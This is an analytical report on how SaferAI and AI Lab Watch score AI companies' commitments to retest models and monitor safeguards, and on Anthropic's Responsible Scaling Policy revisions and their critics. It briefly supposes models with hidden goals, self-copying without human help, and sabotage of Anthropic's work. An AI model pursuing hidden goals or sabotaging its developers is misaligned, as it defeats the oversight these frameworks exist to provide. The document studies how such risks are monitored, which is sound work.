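The scores also don't measure whether a company keeps its promises. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A company may also test more often than its framework requires. SaferAI accepts that it may underrate companies that do more than they write down and overrate those that do less.

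### Rebuilding Anthropic's score for capability monitoring

Evaluation frequency is one of five criteria in SaferAI's score for monitoring KRIs. Anthropic has the highest score, 64%.

| Criterion | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests match the effort of likely attackers | 30% | 75% | 22.5 |
| Evaluation frequency | 25% | 100% | 25.0 |
| Allowance for gains after training | 15% | 50% | 7.5 |
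| Outside review of test methods | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Outside repetition of tests | 15% | 50% | 7.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 64.0 |

Each number in the last column is the weight multiplied by the score. For evaluation frequency, 0.25 × 100 gives 25 points, the largest contribution of the five. The same calculation reproduces every other company's published score.

Anthropic would still lead if a stricter reader lowered its frequency mark from 100% to 75% because of the words "as needed". Its total would fall to about 58%, compared with Microsoft's 50%. With no marks for frequency, its total would be 39%, below Microsoft's.

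OpenAI's total score is 36%, 28 points below Anthropic's, mostly because it lacks a testing schedule. A schedule as good as Anthropic's would raise its total to 61%. OpenAI scores 90% on the first criterion, higher than Anthropic, because it describes several ways of drawing out a model's abilities with what SaferAI considers real expertise. Naver's score of 23% comes entirely from stating when it aims to test for loss of control. It earns nothing for how thoroughly it tests or for involving outsiders.

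### Gains after training and changes outside the model

SaferAI also checks whether a company explains how it accounts for gains after the main training run, such as those from fine-tuning or new tools. The company can describe how it includes existing improvements in its tests or set a safety margin for later ones. It should base the margin on forecasts that use the pace of past progress.

The right margin depends on how often the company tests. Suppose a score of 60 on a hacking test means a model is dangerous, and new tools and techniques usually add 10 points every six months. A company that tests every six months should strengthen its safeguards when a model scores 50, because the model could reach 60 before the next test, and a company that tests once a year should do so at 40. SaferAI adds that the margin should reflect the kind of model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem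 at length before answering, can often do more if the user pays for more computing.

No company scores above 50% on this criterion. Anthropic gets 50% for taking widely available improvements into account when it judges what a model can do. Microsoft also gets 50%, for its six-monthly screening. The screening measures gains that have already happened, but Microsoft doesn't explain how it will allow for gains between screenings. OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind get 25%, and Nvidia gets 10%. The other six get 0%, including Naver, Magic and G42, which each score at least 50% for frequency.

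A model can also become more dangerous without any change in its abilities. For example, a model that makes mistakes when writing malware becomes much more useful to a criminal group that builds software to correct them. One of SaferAI's criteria therefore covers key risk indicators (KRIs) that track the outside world. Its examples include a rise in successful cyberattacks that use AI, the population with access to the model, and better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). A worrying change in one of these indicators should lead to stronger safeguards, just as a higher test score would.

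The paper is inconsistent about which companies monitor changes in risk that come from outside the model's own capabilities. In the full scoring table, DeepMind scores highest at 50%, followed by Meta at 25%, and no other company scores above 10%. But in their summary of each company, Stelling and colleagues describe Meta as the only one that does this monitoring. By either account, at least ten of the twelve frameworks do little or nothing about such changes.

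### Safeguard monitoring

SaferAI gives a framework full marks on its main criterion for safeguard monitoring if the framework describes systematic, continuing checks that the safeguards still meet their KCI thresholds. The company should also show, with a stated level of confidence, that it would notice if the safeguards stopped meeting them, and consider how the monitoring itself might fail.

Companies do worse here than on capability monitoring. SaferAI's combined score covers the main criterion and two criteria on outside involvement. Anthropic and OpenAI share the highest combined score, 43%, and six companies get 10% or less. The median is about 12%, compared with about 21% for capability monitoring.

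The passages that Stelling and colleagues pick out are mostly loose. The firmest, which METR also quotes, requires Anthropic to review systems under its stricter protections "on a reasonable cadence". The duty is clear, but Anthropic can decide later what counts as reasonable. The company scores 50% on the main criterion.

Meta also gets 50%. It says that observing models in use helps it judge whether its safeguards are adequate, and that it will update its framework in response, but it doesn't say how often it will retest safeguards. Cohere gets 25% for continuously monitoring its security controls and testing whether its models respect their guardrails. Although Cohere has the lowest overall score, it scores higher than Microsoft and Amazon on this criterion.

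Stelling and colleagues say that DeepMind leads with 75% because it refers most explicitly to monitoring safeguards, but this is puzzling given the passage they quote. In it, DeepMind writes that it "may" revise its safety cases and safeguards after release "if deemed necessary" in the light of its monitoring. The phrases "may" and "if deemed necessary" make updates discretionary, and the paper elsewhere uses part of this passage as an example of wording that lost DeepMind marks. Stelling and colleagues also note that DeepMind doesn't commit to testing its safeguards periodically.

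The full scoring table gives DeepMind 50%, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and DeepMind's published total of 23% for safeguard monitoring is correct only with that figure. According to the paper, a September 2025 revision lowered DeepMind's score on this criterion, so the 75% may be left over from the earlier version, and 50% is the safer figure to use.

None of the passages highlighted in the results sets an interval for retesting safeguards, so the peer ceiling is less useful to a company here than it is for capability tests. A company that wants a good schedule for capability tests can start from Anthropic's or Naver's wording. If it copied the best provision on each of the three safeguard-monitoring criteria, it would still score only 50%. Stelling and colleagues make a similar distinction between governance, where good practices exist but few companies adopt them, and risk analysis,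 where the methods may not exist yet. Evaluation frequency resembles governance in this respect, while safeguard monitoring resembles risk analysis.

Outside checks are even rarer. One criterion covers independent review of a company's methods for monitoring safeguards. OpenAI scores highest, at 50%, because it promises regular external assessments and audits of its security, but it doesn't promise the same for its protections against misuse. Anthropic gets 25% for expecting security audits to include independent validation of its risk assessments. G42 gets 25% for seeking expert advice "as deemed appropriate".

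The other criterion covers outsiders repeating the safeguard tests or running them in the company's place. Anthropic gets 50%, which Stelling and colleagues attribute to a commitment to share evaluation materials publicly. This makes it easier to repeat a test but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. OpenAI gets 25% for agreeing to work with outside testers if it thinks this is necessary and good testing is available.

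How much loose wording matters depends on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues accept that it may suit a company that uses its framework to learn, since nobody yet knows which practices work best. A regulator or customer who wants to hold the company to its commitments needs something more specific. The phrase "a reasonable cadence" allows Anthropic's staff to adjust the timing of reviews as they learn how quickly attackers adapt, but outsiders cannot tell when a review is late.

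### New risks after release

SaferAI has two criteria for dangers that emerge once people are using a model. Under the first, a company should have a structured process for finding new kinds of risk, or new ways a known risk could lead to harm, and should explain why it expects the process to work. Under the second, it should use what it finds to update its risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to harm. One discovery may require changes to several risk models. For example, if a model turned out to have hidden goals, the company would have to reconsider every account that assumes the model follows instructions.

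Meta scores highest for both finding new risks and acting on them. It holds periodic workshops and threat-modelling exercises, in which experts work out how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe. It also allows for "entirely new risk domains" and promises to design new tests for the scenarios it identifies. For finding new risks, Stelling and colleagues give Meta 50% in their text but 75% in the full table. For acting on them, they give it 75% in both places. They criticise the lack of detail, since Meta doesn't say how often the exercises take place and warns that their "exact format may vary". They add that the process for acting on new risks begins only when a model can enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from start to finish. The process could miss a model that makes one difficult step much easier.

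Most other companies score low on both finding new risks and acting on them. SaferAI writes that nine of the twelve companies get 10% or less on each criterion. Its full table also shows nine for acting on new risks, but only eight for finding them. Cohere gets 50% for finding new risks, and G42 and xAI get 25%. xAI says that it observes how people use its released models, but it appears to look only for kinds of risk already in its framework.

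Companies score even lower on searching for unknown risks before release, with none above 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that adversarial testing may reveal new dangers, and Nvidia says that it may test for "emerging risks", but no company sets out a process specifically for finding risks that aren't on its list. OpenAI's first framework included a team for this, but a later version dropped it. No company scores above 10% for using the findings of open-ended tests in its risk models, either.

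Stelling and colleagues argue that without a process for identifying new risks, a new kind of threat may go unnoticed until it does harm. They suggest that the search could be as simple as a review of published research or could follow a more formal method. A modest version would therefore take little effort, so the low scores for new risks are harder to excuse than those for safeguard monitoring.

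Meta's lead also illustrates the warning about quality. Meta gets the highest marks for openness to unknown risks, but SaferAI notes that its framework doesn't mention loss of control, which most experts would include in any list of risks.

### How much reassessment counts in the total

SaferAI publishes no separate score for reassessment, but readers can calculate one from its weights. Evaluation frequency is worth 25% of capability monitoring, which is 40% of continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the overall score, so evaluation frequency is worth 1.25% of the overall score. The other criteria in the table are worth 0.75% for gains after training, about 0.5% for outside changes in risk, 5% for the three on safeguard monitoring, and 1.25% for the two on new risks. All these criteria together account for about 8.7% of a company's overall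 score.

If only those criteria counted, with SaferAI's weights unchanged, Anthropic would score about 44%, OpenAI 28%, Meta 26%, G42 23%, DeepMind 22%, and Microsoft and Naver 19% each. Cohere would score 12%, Nvidia 8%, Magic 7%, xAI 2% and Amazon 1%. The median would be 19%, almost the same as for the frameworks as a whole.

Some companies, however, do much better or worse on reassessment than they do overall. Amazon scores 18% overall, the same as Microsoft, mainly because of its detailed security measures and clear procedures for deciding on a release, but it earns almost nothing for reassessment. Naver is one of the three lowest-scoring companies overall, but it matches Microsoft on reassessment. G42 is near the top of both rankings, though this result should be treated with slight caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

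The small weights also mean a company can change a reassessment provision with little effect on its total score. If OpenAI adopted Anthropic's testing schedule word for word, it would gain 1.25 points overall, half of what SaferAI awards for an ideal board risk committee. A fall from 75% to 50% on the main safeguard-monitoring criterion would lower the total by half a point. DeepMind's overall score was 20% in July 2025 and was still 20% after the September revision weakened its commitment to monitor safeguards.

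## AI Lab Watch's scorecard

SaferAI gives a company no credit for safety work that its framework leaves out. AI Lab Watch, a website that Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone, also counted public evidence of what companies did, such as published test results. It could have given credit to a company that retested its models without promising to, but its scores show very little about retesting. Stein-Perlman did get a direct answer from Anthropic about it.

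### How the scorecard worked

Stein-Perlman launched the site on 30 April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) explains that he collected actions AI developers could take to improve safety, then evaluated some of the developers against them. He had no funding or organisation behind him. In May 2025 he published a scorecard redone from scratch (*New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, 2025). It covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that SaferAI's study left out.

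The 2025 version groups its criteria into seven categories. Stein-Perlman weighted both the criteria and the categories by how much they currently mattered for safety and how much a criterion could reveal about a company. The second consideration favours practices that outsiders can see, so it would tend to give little weight to a company's repeated internal tests, which are hard to see unless the company publishes them.

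Four of the categories could cover reassessment, and together they make up 53% of the total. Risk assessment covers whether companies find out if their models have dangerous capabilities, or how close they are to having them. Companies can do this with capability tests or with uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Misuse prevention covers whether companies prepare to stop catastrophic misuse by customers who use a model through the company's API. Information sharing covers incidents, risks and capabilities. Planning covers whether companies are ready in case dangerous capabilities appear soon and making AI safe turns out to be difficult.

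The table gives the scores that AI Lab Watch showed on 13 July 2025, in percent, with each category's weight in brackets.

| Company | Risk assessment (27%) | Misuse prevention (12%) | Information sharing (8%) | Planning (6%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44 | 12 | 35 | 14 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind | 29 | 4 | 13 | 26 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 5 | 32 | 0 | 17 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
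| xAI | 1 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Risk assessment contributes about 12 of Anthropic's 27 points (0.27 × 44). If only these four categories counted, with their weights unchanged, Anthropic would score 32%, OpenAI 22% and DeepMind 21%. DeepMind's overall lead over OpenAI therefore comes from the other categories, mainly safety research. Almost all of Meta's 5% also comes from safety research. Meta finishes far behind DeepMind, although SaferAI rated Meta slightly higher than DeepMind that same month.

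### Whether retesting counted

None of the seven category definitions mentions testing a model again after release, checking whether safeguards still work, or revisiting an earlier conclusion about risk. A company that tested a model thoroughly once would fit the risk assessment definition as well as one that repeated the tests every three months. Incidents often provide evidence that should lead to a new assessment, but the information sharing definition covers only reporting them.

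In the passages METR quotes, Microsoft is the only company that firmly promises, with a deadline, to retest models that haven't changed. AI Lab Watch gave it 1% for risk assessment, the same as Meta and xAI. That may be fair, since a promise to test is not a published test result, but it means readers can't use these category scores to compare how well companies provide for retesting.

Stein-Perlman's own recommendations suggest that he gave retesting a low priority. The main text of AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* calls for good capability tests before deployment, so that the results can inform the decision to release. "Do evals regularly" is one line in a footnote listing less important or more speculative actions. When Anthropic lengthened the gap between tests from three months to six, he called the change "fine for now" in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

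According to the same list, companies should monitor users' queries, block suspicious messages and identify suspicious users. These measures are safeguards themselves, not safeguard monitoring in SaferAI's sense, because a company can block thousands of messages a day without knowing what share of the harmful ones get through.

The recommendation closest to a rule for acting on new evidence is "if-then planning", in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model shows a dangerous capability or another warning sign appears. Stein-Perlman argues that this should suit people on both sides of the debate about AI risk, because those who expect no warning signs should also expect the plan to be little burden. But the plan depends on somebody looking for the signs, which means testing or monitoring the model again if they develop after release.

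### The question Anthropic answered

The 2024 scorecard seems to have considered testing after release to some extent. Stein-Perlman was disappointed that Anthropic's policy at the time mentioned evaluation only "during model training and fine-tuning". In late April 2024 he sent several companies questions, and on 1 May he published most of the questions in *Questions for labs* (2024).

Stein-Perlman asked about Anthropic's rule that it would test after every fourfold jump in effective compute and every three months. He pointed out that if effective compute grew less than fourfold in three months, the three-month deadline would always come first. The compute rule would matter only if growth exceeded 256-fold a year (4 × 4 × 4 × 4). He wondered whether the two rules called for different tests, with the three-monthly one re-evaluating an old model using newer tools and prompts.

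Stein-Perlman also asked whether Anthropic tested models while customers were using them. Its policy said what would happen if it became apparent that a deployed model was more capable than the tests had shown. He asked whether Anthropic would discover this through regular tests or because somebody happened to notice. He also asked whether, if Anthropic had two models that were each better than the other at some tasks, it would fully test both every three months.

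The companies barely responded at first. One person replied in a personal capacity without answering any of the questions, and Stein-Perlman failed to reach Microsoft. He later said in *Questions for labs* that he hadn't tried hard to get answers and didn't mean to shame anyone.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic then told Stein-Perlman that the wording was a drafting error. He said Anthropic intended its tests every three months to continue during deployment, had always run them that way, and had clarified the point for the next version of the policy. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's overall score from 45 to 48 after this and other corrections, without saying how much each one contributed.

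This is unusually direct evidence about a reassessment provision, because a staff member explained what the company meant and what it was doing. It is weaker evidence that a rater changed a framework, because Hatfield-Dodds described the clarification as already made, so Anthropic may have noticed the mistake itself. Stein-Perlman also could not check from outside that the tests had taken place.

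### Objections from readers

When the new scorecard appeared in May 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Hatfield-Dodds asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew of no design that would make them less prominent while keeping their value. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

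Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the discussion answered. Each percentage is the share of weighted credit that Stein-Perlman gave a company for the actions on his list. It is not an estimate of how likely the company is to avoid a disaster. A reader had pointed out in 2024 that a company could come first and still be dangerous. Stein-Perlman also warned on his homepage that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and that the weights and many of the scores were largely judgement calls.

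The 2024 version drew more detailed criticism. A reader from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was surprised that Microsoft scored only 1% for risk assessment, since all the companies had promised the White House to assess risks before release. The same reader complained that the scorecard gave too many points for voluntary promises, which are easy to break, though it would be hard to satisfy both complaints at once.

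This reader also thought the deployment category penalised companies for publishing their models' weights, which was not clearly bad. A second reader at first disagreed, then looked at the criteria and called the penalty a bug. One criterion allowed a company to release weights if it had specified a test result that would make it stop. But others required measures such as identity checks on users, which a company can't consistently enforce once anyone can download the model. Some of these measures also weren't worth taking for models that posed little risk.

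Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw. He had put little effort into the criterion because he didn't think fixing it would change any company's score. He suggested that a better criterion would also credit a company that showed it was ready to introduce identity checks once its models reached a reasonable threshold. He admitted that parts of his site contradicted this principle.

The 2025 definition of misuse prevention partly meets the objection, because it concerns models deployed through an API and applies "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm". Meta and DeepSeek, which had published weights, scored 0%, but so did xAI and Microsoft, so open release doesn't fully explain the zeros. In July 2026 the French developer Mistral made the same complaint about the Future of Life Institute's ratings, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities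 grow* (2026). Mistral argued that its customers can build in the controls they need, and that open models allow independent scrutiny.

A company that finds a new danger when it reassesses a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, it can repeat the tests and warn people, but it cannot change the copies they have already downloaded.

### AI Safety Claims

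In 2025 Stein-Perlman also started a companion site, AI Safety Claims, to examine the capability tests behind companies' claims that their models were safe. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* describes problems in the latest reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, and criticises xAI for not testing for dangerous capabilities.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 post from AI Lab Watch, mainly argues that companies published test results without explaining why those results indicated safety. OpenAI reported four biology tests. Its models matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of them, yet OpenAI concluded that the models couldn't meaningfully help novices create biological threats. It didn't say what result would change that conclusion. DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests on chemical and biological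 weapons for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison.

Retesting commits a company to very little unless the company has said what result would overturn its conclusion. It can repeat its tests every three months, see the scores rise, and reach the same conclusion each time. The EU's Code of Practice is meant to prevent this by making developers state such conditions in advance.

DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and that a revision in the next few months might reach the capability threshold itself, which gives a clear reason to test the next version. But Stein-Perlman objected that DeepMind didn't explain where it had set the thresholds or how it would decide that a model had reached the capability threshold.

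He also found signs that companies were underestimating their models. On part of a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one model and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older model. The difference between METR's score and Anthropic's was ten times the apparent improvement between the models, although Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. When DeepMind recalculated its score on its only test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. In one of Meta's cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100% by letting the model reason step by step and use tools.

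Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because too little was public for a systematic analysis. The models are now old, and the examples don't establish how common the problem was, but they do show that repeating a weak test can give a company false confidence.

He tentatively planned to extend AI Safety Claims to safeguards and safety cases, and the need for this soon grew. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), published that August, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, so their safety claims depended on safeguards.

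### After September 2025

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025. Reletter's directory entry for his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, lists 20 issues, the last from that month.

The scores went out of date quickly. The July 2025 scorecard gave xAI 1% for risk assessment, but by late August xAI was saying that its models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the frameworks they had then. The percentages reflect one person's judgment of the companies in mid-2025, before most of the revisions that matter for reassessment. When the project ended, there was also one fewer person reading each company's test reports closely and asking its staff what ambiguous promises meant.

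Nobody appears to have taken over the scorecard. The nearest equivalent still published is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which also considers both what companies do and what they promise. For example, it credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with solid evaluations of its models' ability to do AI research. The institute also gets more cooperation than Stein-Perlman did in 2024. Axios reported that more than half of the companies took part in its latest survey.

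## Anthropic's revisions and its critics

The three-month testing rule that Stein-Perlman asked about in 2024 lasted just under thirteen months. Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, eight times since September 2023, according to the policy's changelog. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 replaced the rules on reassessment, and versions 3.3 and 3.4 adjusted them.

| Version | Regular interval | Other triggers |
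|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests every three months | Every fourfold jump in effective compute, including during training |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements | Fourfold growth in effective compute since the last comprehensive assessment |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Risk Report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model that adds significant risk |
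| 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Report every three to six months, covering models up to 30 days before publication | As in 3.0, with narrower conditions |

### Version 1.0: tests every three months

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 (ASL-3) if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used the regular tests to look for warning signs of level 3.

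In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman quotes the rule that Anthropic would test its models "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training", and "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements".

Alongside this rule, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would pass only if it would still be safe with six times the effective compute. Since the next test came after fourfold growth, a model that passed could not reach the danger threshold through scale alone before Anthropic tested again. For self-copying, the threshold was a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. If a model reached a level before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

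The early reception was fairly good. Before the UK's AI summit in November 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre, found that Anthropic did better than any other AI company on responsible scaling. *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance in more detail and called it "a commendable first step".

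### Version 2.0: from three months to six

Anthropic doubled its reassessment interval in October 2024. Under version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model needs a comprehensive assessment once "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" have accumulated. Anthropic explains in the changelog that the figure "was previously three months" and that the shorter interval led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

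Anthropic (2026) gives a more specific reason on its page of policy updates. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It wrote that the extra days had led to better tests, and that a six-month interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

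These admissions support Anthropic's argument, but they also show the value of a precise deadline. Anthropic could tell that it was three days late and said so publicly. It would be much harder to tell whether a test was late under version 2.0.

Stein-Perlman thought a six-month interval was acceptable for the time being, but he objected to the word "routinely". Anthropic promised to carry out preliminary checks routinely, and a check would lead to a comprehensive assessment if six months had passed since the last one. In his example, Anthropic checks every two months. It checks a model five and a half months after the last comprehensive assessment, when a new one isn't due yet. The next check comes at seven and a half months, so the assessment starts six weeks late without breaking the policy. He wanted Anthropic to promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

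An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied that the policy already said this. Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic surely intended it to. He mainly complained that loose wording made it harder to state what Anthropic had committed to when he compared it with other companies.

Another reader pointed out that the two versions define the testing interval differently. Version 1.0 implied that Anthropic had to finish each round of tests within three months of the last. In version 2.0, the six-month interval applies to when a round begins, and Anthropic says it should "ideally" reach a decision within about a month after that. Even if everything goes to plan, seven months can pass between one set of results and the next.

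Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision, saying that nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence. It instead required informal forecasts of how much a model would improve before the next comprehensive assessment. A company that tests less often needs a larger safety margin, so it is unfortunate that Anthropic gave up its fixed margin when it lengthened the interval between assessments.

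Version 2.0 was stronger in other ways. Anthropic said explicitly that its preliminary checks covered existing models as well as new ones, which settled the ambiguity Stein-Perlman had raised in the spring. It also promised to revisit and re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, although it did not promise to repeat the attacks it had used to test them.

### SaferAI's two verdicts

SaferAI called version 2.0 a step backwards, mainly because it was less precise. The testing interval was a secondary objection. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds and specific safeguards with general descriptions, and was in effect asking people to trust it. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

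Papadatos contrasted the 50% success rate on self-copying tasks with a new threshold, which a model would reach if it could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. The comparison is a little unfair, because the new threshold did not replace the self-copying one. Anthropic had turned the self-copying threshold into a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. But the checkpoint has no percentage either, so Papadatos was right about the direction of the change.

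A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* checked SaferAI's claim point by point and agreed with about half of it. In the commenter's view, the new policy had a much higher threshold for AI research and a weaker standard for deployment safeguards, but its security standard was no weaker. The commenter also found the new policy vaguer overall, though the old one had not been very precise.

A year later, SaferAI gave Anthropic 100% for evaluation frequency under the same six-month rule. This is consistent with the 2024 criticism, which was mostly about thresholds and safeguards, but the score doesn't show that Anthropic had halved the frequency of its tests. SaferAI's criterion rewards a schedule based on time and compute, but not a short interval, so Anthropic's original rule would presumably have scored about as well.

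### The last versions with a testing schedule

Anthropic left both triggers unchanged in the next two revisions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 2.1, from March 2025, it promised to reconsider its list of capability thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards, which doesn't require new tests on a model. In version 2.2, from May 2025, it narrowed the group of insiders that its ASL-3 security had to stop.

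By then the thresholds were becoming difficult to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do all the work of a junior researcher, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, it made regular risk reports central to a new policy.

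### Version 3.0: reports in place of test dates

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer specifies when the company will repeat its capability tests. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out how Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, the test results and other evidence, the safeguards and how well they work, and an overall estimate of the risk. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk and describe any notable changes in its safeguards since the last report.

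Anthropic must produce an analysis between Risk Reports if it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than any in the latest report. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

The new rule is better than the old one for models that have been in use for a while. Under version 2.0, an older model would rarely need another comprehensive assessment once Anthropic had assessed a more capable successor. Risk Reports must now cover every publicly available model, whether or not it has changed, though Anthropic can analyse similar models together. The reports also cover safeguards on the same schedule as capabilities, so both the KRIs and the KCIs, in SaferAI's terms, should get some attention at least twice a year.

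Version 3.0 is weaker as a rule about testing. It drops the fourfold compute trigger and lets Anthropic decide for itself whether a model is "significantly more capable". Each report must include test results, but they don't have to be new, so Anthropic could meet its deadline by discussing old results as long as it was open about doing so. Version 3.0 also replaces the yearly re-approval of safeguards, which required a formal decision that they still met a standard, with a looser requirement to discuss how well they work. It would probably score lower than the previous version on SaferAI's criterion for evaluation frequency, because it has an interval but no compute trigger.

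The new policy includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals but describes them as "not hard commitments". One goal, on safeguard monitoring, is for Anthropic's own staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.

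Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. The decision about redaction belongs to Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer in charge of the policy, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone who works there.

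The largest change is that Anthropic no longer commits to pausing on its own if it can't keep risks acceptably low. It now promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have good safety measures. This also affects reassessment, because Anthropic no longer has to strengthen its safeguards or stop after a bad test result. Version 3.0 instead requires it to publish the result and explain its decision.

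### The case for the change

Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic would then lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It concedes that a situation in which only the careful developers pause "has not yet arisen".

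Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had worked with METR in 2023 on the original idea of responsible scaling policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He argues that the severe consequences attached to the higher thresholds were distorting the company's judgement about whether its models had crossed them. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one, it would have had to meet security standards that he thought it could reach only by pausing, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were not there yet. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

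Karnofsky also doubts that tests can support the kind of rule Anthropic had. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects a long period in which developers can neither prove that their models are safe nor persuade anyone else that they are dangerous. A pause then might look like a false alarm.

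Karnofsky has some evidence that regular reports influence behaviour. Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, and afterwards, when staff wanted to loosen a filter or exempt a customer from it, colleagues often reminded them that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this discourages risky changes without forbidding them. This is an insider's account of a single company, but it describes a plausible way for a reassessment to matter even without a penalty. He accepts that nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good. He is relying on outsiders to compare them with other companies' reports, which is roughly what the raters do.

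### The critics

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund write that their first reaction to the policy was rather negative, but that they became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and since version 2.0 a footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. They think it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise the company won't follow. They also welcome the inclusion of internal models and write that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

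Williams and Freund still have serious concerns. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more attention than admitting in a report that the risk is too high and defending the release anyway. They also worry that other companies may cite Anthropic to justify weakening their frameworks, without adding reports or roadmaps. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. Williams and Freund say the company will "effectively be grading its own homework" until there are independent organisations able to do it, and that it could do more to help create them.

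The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic has abandoned many of its earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. People had relied on these commitments when making important decisions, so he asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and how much it had gained from people believing them. In a second post on the details, he points out that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, and concludes that the whole arrangement rests on trust.

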